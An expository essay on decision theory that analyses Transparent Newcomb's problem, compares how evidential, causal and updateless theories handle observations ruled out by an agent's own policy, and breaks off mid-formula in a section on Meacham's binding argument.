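# Transparent Newcomb and observations ruled out by the agent's own policy

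## The problem with two visible boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and what it wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. In the transparent version, the agent can see the money before choosing. If the predictor never errs, an agent with a settled way of choosing can never make certain observations. Decision theorists disagree about how evidence and expected utility should work for such an agent.

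### Newcomb's original problem

An agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the large box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor has been right in 99% of past cases. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does can change the contents of the large box.

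There is a good argument for each choice. One-boxers almost always find the million and two-boxers almost never do, so an agent that learns it is about to one-box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent that learns it is about to two-box should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already either there or not there, and in both cases the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the large box alone.

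In both arguments, dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same convention, and the problem does not depend on it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% favoured one-boxing.

### Seeing the money first

In Transparent Newcomb, the large box is transparent as well, so the agent sees what it holds before choosing. The agent observes either *full*, when the large box holds $1,000,000, or *empty*, when it holds nothing. The payoffs are unchanged.

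| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The idea behind Transparent Newcomb predates the name. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) described a variant in which the subject is to "take the contents of the opaque box first and learn what it is", and may then take or leave the thousand. Opening the large box instead of looking through it makes no difference to the decision, since either way the agent knows what it holds before deciding about the small one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes the passage and warns that John Broome, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit also use "transparency" in connection with Newcomb's problem, but to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

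Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher also changed the predictor's task. In his version, the predictor must foresee how the agent would respond to a certain observation, which is not necessarily what the agent actually does. Without this change, the problem can be inconsistent.

### What the predictor has to predict

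In the original problem, the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent will one-box. Using the same rule when the box is transparent creates a difficulty, because an agent who can see into the box may let its choice depend on what it sees. Philosophers do state the transparent problem this way. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version, for example, a demon puts in the million if it predicts that the participant will one-box, and nothing if it predicts that the participant will two-box.

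A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent could receive. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies. An agent may always one-box or always two-box. It may one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one; the essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls this agent a conformist. Or it may two-box on seeing a full box and one-box on seeing an empty one, which makes it a rebel. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) models an agent that tosses coins as one that observes a source of randomness before it decides. Such an agent needs no separate treatment, because its policy assigns an action to each combination of coin result and box contents.

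The simple rule fails for the rebel. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the box is full, and the rebel sees this and two-boxes. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the box is empty, and the rebel one-boxes. Either forecast would be false, so more intelligence or better information would not help the predictor.

The conformist causes the opposite problem. If the forecast is one-boxing, the box is full and the conformist one-boxes. If the forecast is two-boxing, the box is empty and the conformist two-boxes. Both forecasts come true, so the rule doesn't determine what is in the box, and whoever states the problem has to add a default. The rule determines the contents only for agents who ignore what they see, because for them exactly one forecast comes true.

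MacDermott and colleagues show that the problem with the rebel doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. Suppose the claim is only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes, and empty in 99% of the cases where the agent two-boxes. The rebel one-boxes only in front of an empty box, so the box is full in none of its one-boxing cases. This statistical claim is therefore false for the rebel, even though it assumes neither perfect prediction nor causation.

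The same fault appears in a graph of the problem, where each variable has arrows coming from the variables its probability depends on. The simple rule needs an arrow from the decision to the prediction, because the prediction is supposed to match the decision. It also needs an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing. These two arrows form a loop, which Bayesian networks, the standard graphs for this purpose, do not allow.

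MacDermott and colleagues discuss three remedies. One, from Christopher Meacham's 2010 paper "Binding and Its Consequences", is to ban agents from following policies that falsify the prediction. This keeps the predictor accurate, but it is not very satisfying, because even a simple machine with a light sensor could be a rebel. A ban on rebels alone would also leave the conformist's box undetermined.

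In Drescher's remedy, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, the predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on receiving one stated observation. It fills the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. Each of the four policies determines whether the agent would do so. The rebel would two-box on seeing the box full, so the predictor leaves it empty. The rebel then one-boxes and wins nothing, but the forecast is still correct because it covered only what the rebel would do on seeing a full box.

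We can picture such a predictor as running a model of the agent once, with a full box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that this trial cannot distinguish the conformist from the agent that always one-boxes, or the rebel from the agent that always two-boxes. Drescher's rule doesn't require the predictor to distinguish them.

The remaining remedy is a general principle that includes Drescher's rule as a special case. MacDermott and colleagues propose that accurate predictions should depend on the agent's decision rule (in a problem with one decision, its policy) and not on the decision itself. This removes the loop because the arrow into the prediction now starts from the decision rule, which is in place before the agent sees anything. Any statistical link between policy and prediction is then consistent with any response to what the agent sees. The principle also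 permits a rule that depends on the agent's response to an *empty* box, though that makes a different problem.

Drescher's rule has a drawback, which is that the predictor must be right about a response the agent may never make. An agent that sees an empty box never shows what it would have done with a full one, so only full boxes test the predictor. If a predictor left every box empty, no observer could show that it was wrong. Calling the predictor accurate is therefore a stipulation about what agents *would* do, and a perfect track record is not enough to establish it.

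### Four policies and a perfect predictor

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes a perfect predictor, one with zero probability of error. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the million, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The agent's policy therefore determines both what the agent sees and what it wins.

| Policy | What the agent sees | What the agent wins | Observation the policy rules out |
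|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | Full | $1,000,000 | Empty |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty (conformist) | Full | $1,000,000 | Empty |
| Two-box whatever it sees | Empty | $1,000 | Full |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty (rebel) | Empty | $0 | Full |

A policy *rules out* an observation when an agent with that policy has zero probability of seeing it. In the perfect case, every policy rules out one of the two observations.

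The largest payoff, $1,001,000, does not appear in the table. An agent can win it only by two-boxing in front of a full box, and any agent with a policy of doing so finds the box empty. If the predictor sometimes erred, such an agent would occasionally win the $1,001,000. With an error rate of 1%, it would still average far less than an agent that one-boxes when it sees a full box.

The first two policies win the same amount because they differ only in the response to an empty box, which neither agent ever sees. If an agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, its plan for an empty one doesn't affect its winnings. The response to a full box does affect them, even if the agent never gives it. An agent that would two-box on seeing a full box never sees one, because that planned response keeps the million out of the box.

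### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story that goes back to Derek Parfit has the same structure without the boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city, but only if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver has no way to enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, should the agent pay?

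Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to one-boxing in the transparent problem. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand behind. The payoffs match if the agent's own $1,000 counts as the small box and survival counts as the million. An agent that survives has $1,000,000 if it pays and $1,001,000 if it refuses, while an agent that dies in the desert still has its $1,000.

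Only the $0 outcome has no counterpart in the hitchhiker problem, because an agent left in the desert cannot give its money away. The hitchhiker's policy therefore consists only of its response in the city, and the driver's choice depends on that response. If the driver never errs, an agent whose policy is to refuse to pay never reaches the city, so its policy rules out the observation that it has arrived.

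Some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they judge the cases differently because the vivid image in one story is money sitting in a box, and in the other it is death in the desert. Cheating a rescuer also raises a moral issue that outwitting a predictor does not. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems fair, but it doesn't particularly support one-boxing, because if the two cases really are equivalent, a convinced two-boxer can respond by refusing to pay.

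### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

How should an agent take account of what it sees? The standard tool is conditional probability, and the standard definition is the ratio formula:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that B holds. Suppose the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it holds before it sees the box, assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four policies being its own. In the perfect case, two of the four policies lead to a full box, so P(full) = 1/2. If the agent then sees full, it can update without difficulty. The probability that it is a conformist becomes (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, and the probability that it is a rebel becomes 0 / (1/2) = 0.

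An agent may be certain that it two-boxes whatever it sees. For this agent P(full) = 0, so the formula for the probability of anything given full returns 0/0. This is undefined, because x = 0/0 would mean that x × 0 = 0, which is true of every number x. The agent therefore gets no answer about the predictor, the money or its own next move given full. If P(full) were one in a billion, the formula would still give an answer.

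The main decision theories differ in what they ask an agent to condition on, so the gap affects them differently. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it and on everything observed. MacDermott and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

where U is utility, D is the decision and Obs is what the agent observes.

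*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In its formula, E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o], *do* marks an imagined intervention that sets the action and leaves everything the action does not cause unchanged. *Updateless evidential decision theory* (updateless EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the policy with the highest E[U | policy], the expected utility conditional on having that policy, without conditioning on the observation received.

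Suppose an agent in the perfect case is unsure of its own policy, with the even prior described above, and sees a full box. If it follows CDT, it needs only P(full) to be greater than zero, which it is. Intervening on the action doesn't change what is in the box, so the expected value is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing.

If the agent follows EDT, it has to condition on the action and the observation together. One-boxing in front of a full box again has an expected utility of $1,000,000. But every policy that would two-box in front of a full box leads to an empty one, so the probability of that combination is zero on any prior that treats the predictor as perfect, however uncertain the agent is about its own policy. The expected utility of two-boxing on seeing a full box is therefore undefined, and the agent cannot compare it with the million. This problem does not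 arise with an empty box, since one policy leads to two-boxing in front of it and another leads to one-boxing there.

To handle such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate in their statement of EDT that the agent does not consider actions of probability zero. Taken literally, this rule makes the agent one-box on seeing the million, since no other action remains under consideration, but that is hardly an argument for one-boxing. Following Wolfgang Spohn, they observe that extreme priors can make such an agent do anything, whatever else it knows. For example, an agent certain that it will take $1 rather than $100 cannot condition on taking the $100, so it takes the $1.

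## The case for updating on what is seen and taking both boxes

Suppose the predictor has an error rate of 1% and the agent is unsure how it will choose. Every combination of box contents and action then has a nonzero probability, and an EDT agent that sees the million should take both boxes.

This may come as a surprise, since EDT is famous as the theory of one-boxers. In the original problem an EDT agent takes one box because its choice is evidence about what the large box holds. Looking into the box uses that evidence up. Once the agent has seen the million, the probability that the box is full is 1, whichever action it goes on to consider. Yudkowsky and Soares work out what is left:

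E[U | two-box, full] = $1,001,000

E[U | one-box, full] = $1,000,000

The error rate appears nowhere in these values. They would be the same if the predictor were right 51% of the time.

If an agent that sees the million learns that it is about to two-box, it learns only that the predictor has made a mistake. Under the even prior over the four policies, half of the policies two-box in front of a full box, and an agent with one of them sees a full box 1% of the time, so P(full and two-box) = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Since P(full) is 0.5, an agent that sees the million gives itself a 1% chance of two-boxing. Finding itself in that 1% would be unexpected but welcome, because it would get $1,000 more than by one-boxing. One-boxing can't give it further good news about the box, because it already knows what the box contains. If the box is empty, the agent again takes both, because two-boxing gets it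 $1,000 and one-boxing gets it nothing.

A CDT agent calculates the same two figures. The theories differ over whether the probability of a full box should vary with the action the agent considers, but once the agent has seen that the box is full, that probability is 1 for both actions. The two theories can disagree only while the agent is unsure of something that matters to it and that its action does not cause.

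### The evidentialist's favourite argument

This agreement is awkward for evidentialists, who can usually point out that agents who follow EDT end up richer. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, describe the "why ain'cha rich?" challenge as the best-known argument for EDT. The challenge is to explain why two-boxers, if they are so clever, go home with only a thousand dollars, when we can know in advance that EDT agents will get a better return than CDT agents in problems like Newcomb's.

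In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells distinguishes two versions of the argument. The first is that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, and one-boxing does. Wells objects that an option's expected return is its evidential expected utility, so this version assumes its conclusion. The better version is an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is better.

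Both versions of the argument favour EDT in the original problem, but only one does when the boxes are transparent. An agent who sees a full box expects a higher return from taking both, so the version that Wells calls question-begging still supports EDT. But EDT agents are now as poor as CDT agents, because the predictor foresees that they would take both boxes and nearly always leaves the large one empty. Agents who would leave the thousand behind nearly always find the million. If EDT agents' wealth was a sign of good advice in the original problem, their poverty is a sign of bad advice here. An evidentialist who wants to take both boxes has to explain why this poverty doesn't count against EDT, and the standard explanation comes from causal decision theorists.

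### Rewarding predicted irrationality

Gibbard and Harper gave that explanation on behalf of causal decision theorists. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis quotes with approval their moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis adds that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose.

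Wells illustrates the point with a problem in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and almost always collects $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and almost always collects $1,000. Blue is far richer, but only because Blue gets better opportunities. Nobody would infer that Blue chooses well, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month. Wells says the same of an agent that looks into the box in Newcomb's problem and still takes only one. Such an agent does better on average than any evidentialist, but only because of the boxes it faces.

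Lewis did not think evidentialists could ever need this defence. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million only if it foresees the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice becomes excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard and contradicts the assumption that it was irrational. Lewis concluded that a predictor can richly reward evidential irrationality only by surprise, and that one-boxers can therefore consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's moral.

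That argument assumes an agent that cannot see the money. When the agent can see it, neither action is evidence about whether the million is there, so leaving the thousand behind is irrational by EDT's standard, yet the predictor fills the box for agents that would do so. An EDT agent could work all of this out the day before. Transparent Newcomb therefore gives evidentialists a reason to accept that irrationality can be rewarded, which Lewis thought they were free to deny, and accepting it weakens their best-known argument for one-boxing in the original problem.

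Yudkowsky and Soares reject the moral. They grant that a predictor could reward agents for following a silly rule, such as always picking the alphabetically first action, and that this would not count in the rule's favour. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how it reaches the decision. Any agent can qualify for the million by predictably leaving the thousand. This shows that the problem isn't rigged against a particular theory. But Gibbard and Harper may not need it to be, since their reply requires only that the prediction comes before the choice and that some agents face better boxes than others.

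Ahmed (2019) raises another objection in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, which calls the reply the "opportunity defence" and compares it with Frankfurt cases. In these cases, a person acts for their own reasons while a hidden intervener stands ready to prevent them from doing anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that such a person lacks opportunities cannot use the defence. Ahmed's target is the causal two-boxer, but an evidentialist who gives up the defence loses the best excuse for ending up poor in Transparent Newcomb.

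### The million in plain view

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz defends two-boxing against functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. An FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the thousand because, if its decision function led to two-boxing there, the box would probably be empty. Schwarz replies that the agent can see that the box is full, and that what it would have held if the decision function had a different output has no bearing on the choice.

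Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Whether agents see a million or an empty box, those that take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those that see the same thing and take only one. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see a million. Schwarz accepts that this comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that scores well over its lifetime, but not that it settles what the agent should do once it has seen what is in the box.

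Neither measure of success is neutral. Comparing agents who face the same box leaves out how their dispositions influence what is in it, which is what one-boxers care about, while comparing average winnings includes that influence. In a parallel case of blackmail, Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay and Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, but he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

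### When the predictor cannot err

The argument so far assumes that the predictor has some chance of error. If the predictor is perfect, the expected utility of two-boxing in front of a full box is undefined for an EDT agent, so the agent can no longer conclude that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent that is unsure what it will choose can still conclude this, so the two theories no longer agree.

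Changing what the predictor forecasts only changes which combinations of observation and action have no value. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. Then no agent ever one-boxes in front of an empty box, so that combination has no value. If the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, the agent can't two-box in front of a full box or one-box in front of an empty one, so EDT is undefined whatever the agent sees.

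The usual repair is to add a little noise by requiring the agent to think the predictor might get this case wrong. With any positive error rate, an agent who sees the million can again expect $1,001,000 from taking both boxes. The case for two-boxing therefore depends on error being possible, but not on how likely it is.

This gap differs from the one facing an agent that is certain of its own choice, such as an agent sure to take $1 rather than $100. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such agents from their calculation for the full box. An agent certain that it will one-box in front of a full box cannot evaluate taking both boxes, even if the predictor decides by tossing a coin, because the problem comes from what the agent believes about itself.

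*Two-boxing is irrational* bases an argument on this kind of certainty in the original problem. It points out that when an agent makes up its mind to two-box, the probability of a million conditional on one-boxing becomes undefined rather than lower, so the agent never acquires grounds to deny that one-boxing would bring the million. Lewis had already argued against giving such certainty any role in deliberation. He argued that an agent that is still deliberating is not yet sure what it will do, and that for one that is sure, the distinction between rational and irrational choices is no longer meaningful.

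Lewis's answer seems right about self-certainty, but it doesn't help with a perfect predictor. An agent who sees a full box can be undecided and still be unable to assign a value to two-boxing. Supposing that the agent's hand might slip doesn't help either, because a perfect predictor would foresee the slip and leave the box empty, and a predictor that missed it would not be perfect.

An agent that is certain of its own choice except for the chance of a slip can assign a value to the action it expects not to take, though not always a sensible one. Yudkowsky and Soares vary the $1 and $100 example so that the agent takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes its brain, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, it expects to lose $900 overall, so an EDT agent with these beliefs takes the $1.

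### Paying not to look

Even when the predictor can err, an EDT agent may prefer not to see what is in the opaque box. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the box for free, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor is 90% reliable and forecasts only whether the agent will take one box or two. If the agent doesn't look, it will one-box, for an expected 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If it looks, it will two-box whatever it sees, for an expected 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So it will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, while a CDT agent looks and takes both boxes.

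Whether a blindfold helps depends on the prediction rule. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in their version too, but their predictor forecasts what the agent would do on *seeing* a full box. An agent that knows it would then take both boxes should expect an empty box with or without a blindfold, so it is hard to see how the blindfold would help.

A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good suggests that it is irrational to pay to avoid information. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state it as the rule that a rational agent makes any free and relevant observation before choosing. The rule follows because picking the best act separately for each possible observation cannot have a lower expected utility than picking one act for all of them. But Good assumes that each state of the world has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering, and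 this assumption fails for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed and Salow also deny that the theorem is a platitude. They describe an agent whose glance at an unmarked clock narrows the hand's position to three adjacent numbers, with the true one in the middle. If the true number is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa. An agent who looks will therefore always bet wrongly on whether the number is odd or even, and does better not to look.

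Wells admits that EDT agents who pay the fee in the Newcomb version still end up richer than CDT agents. He constructs another problem to find a case where avoiding information costs EDT agents money. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it with no added benefit. A predictor turns a light on if the box holds the check and the agent will take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and the agent will pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. Looking at the light is free, and choosing without looking costs $2,000.

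Suppose an EDT agent trusts this predictor completely. If the light is on, paying for the box guarantees the check and a gain of $3,000, while taking it for free brings a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average, while taking the box for free loses $4,000 for certain. The agent would therefore pay $3,000 either way. It foresees this and spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, for an average overall loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

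A fair coin fills the box, so the evidentialist cannot blame unequal opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim holds. It argues that his example can be turned into four different problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them.

### Binding oneself in advance

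An agent that hears about Transparent Newcomb before the predictor makes its forecast can bind itself to leave the thousand if it sees a full box, which is a better remedy than looking away. If the predictor has a 1% error rate and the agent can still take the thousand when the box is empty, the agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Without the binding it expects $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,010 to bind itself. A CDT agent would pay just as much, because binding itself then causes the predictor to fill the box.

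Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, and they find it odd that a correct theory of choice should lead agents to abandon it as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence and hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

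Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb’s Problem* (2022), agrees that binding is right but denies that anything follows about the later choice. An agent that has bound itself becomes a kind of automaton that carries out its plan when the boxes appear, without deciding anything. It can therefore one-box without ever having rationally decided to.

Schwarz also doesn't think agents should bind themselves to one-boxing in case they meet such a predictor. They might instead meet a demon that puts a million in an opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone would take both boxes from this demon, but habitual two-boxers would leave with $1,001,000 and habitual one-boxers with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either encounter is more likely. That is doubtful if ordinary life resembles the hitchhiker's dealings with the driver, since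 people often reward those they expect to keep a bargain and seldom punish them for it. But the relative likelihood of these encounters bears only on which habits to acquire. Schwarz still thinks an agent that did not bind itself and now sees the million should take both boxes.

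## Choosing a whole policy before looking

An agent that follows updateless EDT gets the benefit of committing in advance without having to commit. MacDermott and colleagues imagine an agent that already sees the million, realises that it would have liked to commit to leaving the thousand, and leaves it even though it made no commitment. A predictor that is right 99% of the time will probably have foreseen this and so put the million there.

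The agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility conditional on having it:

E[U | π] = P(full | π) × U(full, π(full)) + P(empty | π) × U(empty, π(empty))

Here π(full) is the action the policy assigns to a full box, and U(full, π(full)) is the payoff for taking that action when the box is full. The formula includes both observations, regardless of which one the agent has received. The agent uses its actual observation only after finding the best policy, to look up the action that policy assigns to that observation.

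The agent can do this calculation for the first time after seeing the million, as long as it uses the probabilities it had before it looked.

### The four policies with a 1% error rate

Suppose the predictor follows Drescher's rule and 1% of its forecasts are wrong. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box then has a 0.99 probability of seeing one, while an agent that would two-box has a 0.01 probability.

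| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty (conformist) | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box whatever it sees | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty (rebel) | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

The updateless EDT agent therefore follows the conformist policy, leaving the $1,000 if the box is full and taking it if the box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues also give the totals of $990,010 and $11,000, although their working for the $11,000 uses $1,000,000 where it should use $1,001,000.

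An agent that two-boxes when it sees a full box gets an extra $1,000 whenever the box is full, but its chance of a full box is 1% instead of 99%. Its response to an empty box doesn't affect that chance, because the predictor ignores it. Taking the $1,000 when the box is empty adds $10 to the expected utility of an agent that one-boxes on full, and $990 to that of an agent that two-boxes on full.

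The predictor's error rate matters in this calculation, but it doesn't matter to an EDT agent that has already seen the million. An updateless EDT agent one-boxes when the box is full only if the error rate is below 999/1,999, which is just under 50%. If the predictor tosses a coin, its error rate is 50%, so the agent takes both boxes.

An updateless EDT agent that leaves the $1,000 can agree with Schwarz that taking both boxes now would get it $1,001,000, but it denies that this should settle the choice.

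### Why a ruled-out observation causes no division by zero

Suppose the predictor is perfect. An agent whose policy is to two-box whatever it sees will then never see a full box. EDT can't assign a value to two-boxing after seeing a full box, because it would have to divide by the probability of that happening, which is zero. An updateless EDT agent avoids this problem because it divides only by the probability of having the policy.

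On the even prior over the four policies, the agent has this policy and sees a full box with probability 0, and it has this policy and sees an empty box with probability 1/4. The ratio formula then gives

P(full | two-box always) = 0 / (1/4) = 0

P(empty | two-box always) = (1/4) / (1/4) = 1

and the expected utility of the policy is

0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

The ruled-out observation has a weight of zero in the sum. The agent never works out what to believe given that it has this policy and sees a full box.

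The agent takes the $1,001,000 from the problem's payoffs, which specify what two-boxing in front of a full box would pay even if nobody ever does it. If the first term were P(full | π) × E[U | π, full], the second factor would be undefined because P(full | π) is zero, so the whole term would be undefined too. The agent could also leave out any observation that has probability zero given the policy, and the total would be the same.

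The same method gives $1,000,000 for each of the two policies that one-box on full, and $0 for the rebel. Because those two policies tie, updateless EDT requires one-boxing on a full box but allows either response to an empty one. The values in the table approach these values as the error rate approaches zero, so updateless EDT, unlike EDT, does not break down when the error rate reaches zero.

These results don't depend on the prior over policies, as long as every policy has nonzero probability. A policy has the same expected utility whether the agent gives it a probability of one in a billion or 1/4. The division by zero would return only for a policy that the agent is certain it does not have.

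### Dai's updateless decision theory

The idea of deciding without updating comes largely from Wei Dai, who described it on the online forum LessWrong in August 2009. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S at one or more points, and the agent has preferences about how the larger program runs. For each possible output, the agent works out how the whole world program would run if S returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

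Transparent Newcomb can be written in this form. The world program first computes what S returns on the input "full". It fills the box if the answer is one-boxing, leaves it empty if the answer is two-boxing, and then runs S on whatever the box shows. S therefore one-boxes on "full", because returning two-boxing on that input would leave the box empty and lose the million.

Dai's agent does no explicit Bayesian updating. If it finds that some possible world programs never run S on the input it has received, and that nothing in them depends on its output for that input, it can ignore those programs. It doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1. That rescaling fails when the observation has probability zero.

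An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The agent's input is the list of balls drawn so far, and the best output for each list is the proportion of red balls among those that remain. The updateless agent therefore gives the same answers as one that updates after each draw.

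The two kinds of agent act differently when someone's behaviour depends on what the agent would do after a different observation. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. A fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent is asked for $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor forecasts that it would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is accurate. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends up with $100 either way.

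The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both EDT and CDT dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, because their followers refuse to pay when asked, though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of updatelessness than Transparent Newcomb, because an agent that pays on heads gets nothing in return (the reward comes only on tails), while an agent that leaves the thousand in front of a full box still gets the million.

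### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's original theory selects one output for the input received. In February 2010 Dai changed it to select a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a policy in the sense used here. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the original, called UDT1, the agent computes for each output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

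where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world programs, and M gives the probability of each history if the agent were to return Y on input X. In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent computes for each mapping f

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and returns whatever the best mapping assigns to X. The input plays no part until that last step. An agent that remembers the best mapping never has to calculate expected utility again.

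A coordination game shows why the change was needed. Two runs of the same program receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each returns A or B. Each run earns $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. A UDT1 agent that receives the input 1 looks for the best output for that input alone, but neither letter is better until it knows what the other run will return, so the two runs could both return A and earn nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares mappings from inputs to outputs, finds that "A on 1, B on 2" is among the best, and follows it in both runs.

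In Transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, one-boxing is the better response to a full box and two-boxing is the better response to an empty one, whatever the agent would do in the other case. Choosing the two responses separately therefore leads to the same policy as choosing them together.

Updateless EDT has the same structure as UDT1.1, with M read as an ordinary conditional probability. Dai left M unspecified, calling it a "mathematical intuition" about what follows from the program's output. MacDermott and colleagues think that Dai's theory and updateless EDT probably disagree about the smoking lesion, a problem in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but does not cause it. They think the kind of dependence Dai had in mind is closer to that of FDT, so his theory is better described as a precursor to updateless EDT than as the same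 theory.

### Meacham's argument from binding

Christopher Meacham arrived at a similar formula from a dispute about agents who cannot bind themselves. In one disputed case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. Each piece is worth having, whatever Eve does about the others, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Under the usual theories, Eve accepts every piece and is expelled, though she would have avoided expulsion if she could have bound herself to stop. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that the theories are sound and that Eve's inability to bind herself is to blame.

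Meacham (2009) rejects this defence in a draft of *Binding and Its Consequences*. Doing well in a problem where Eve can bind herself doesn't excuse doing badly in the original, because they are different problems. The excuse would work if no rule could avoid the disaster without binding, but a rule can tell agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. Following such a rule takes no willpower, foresight or earlier act of commitment.

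Meacham's rule evaluates a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

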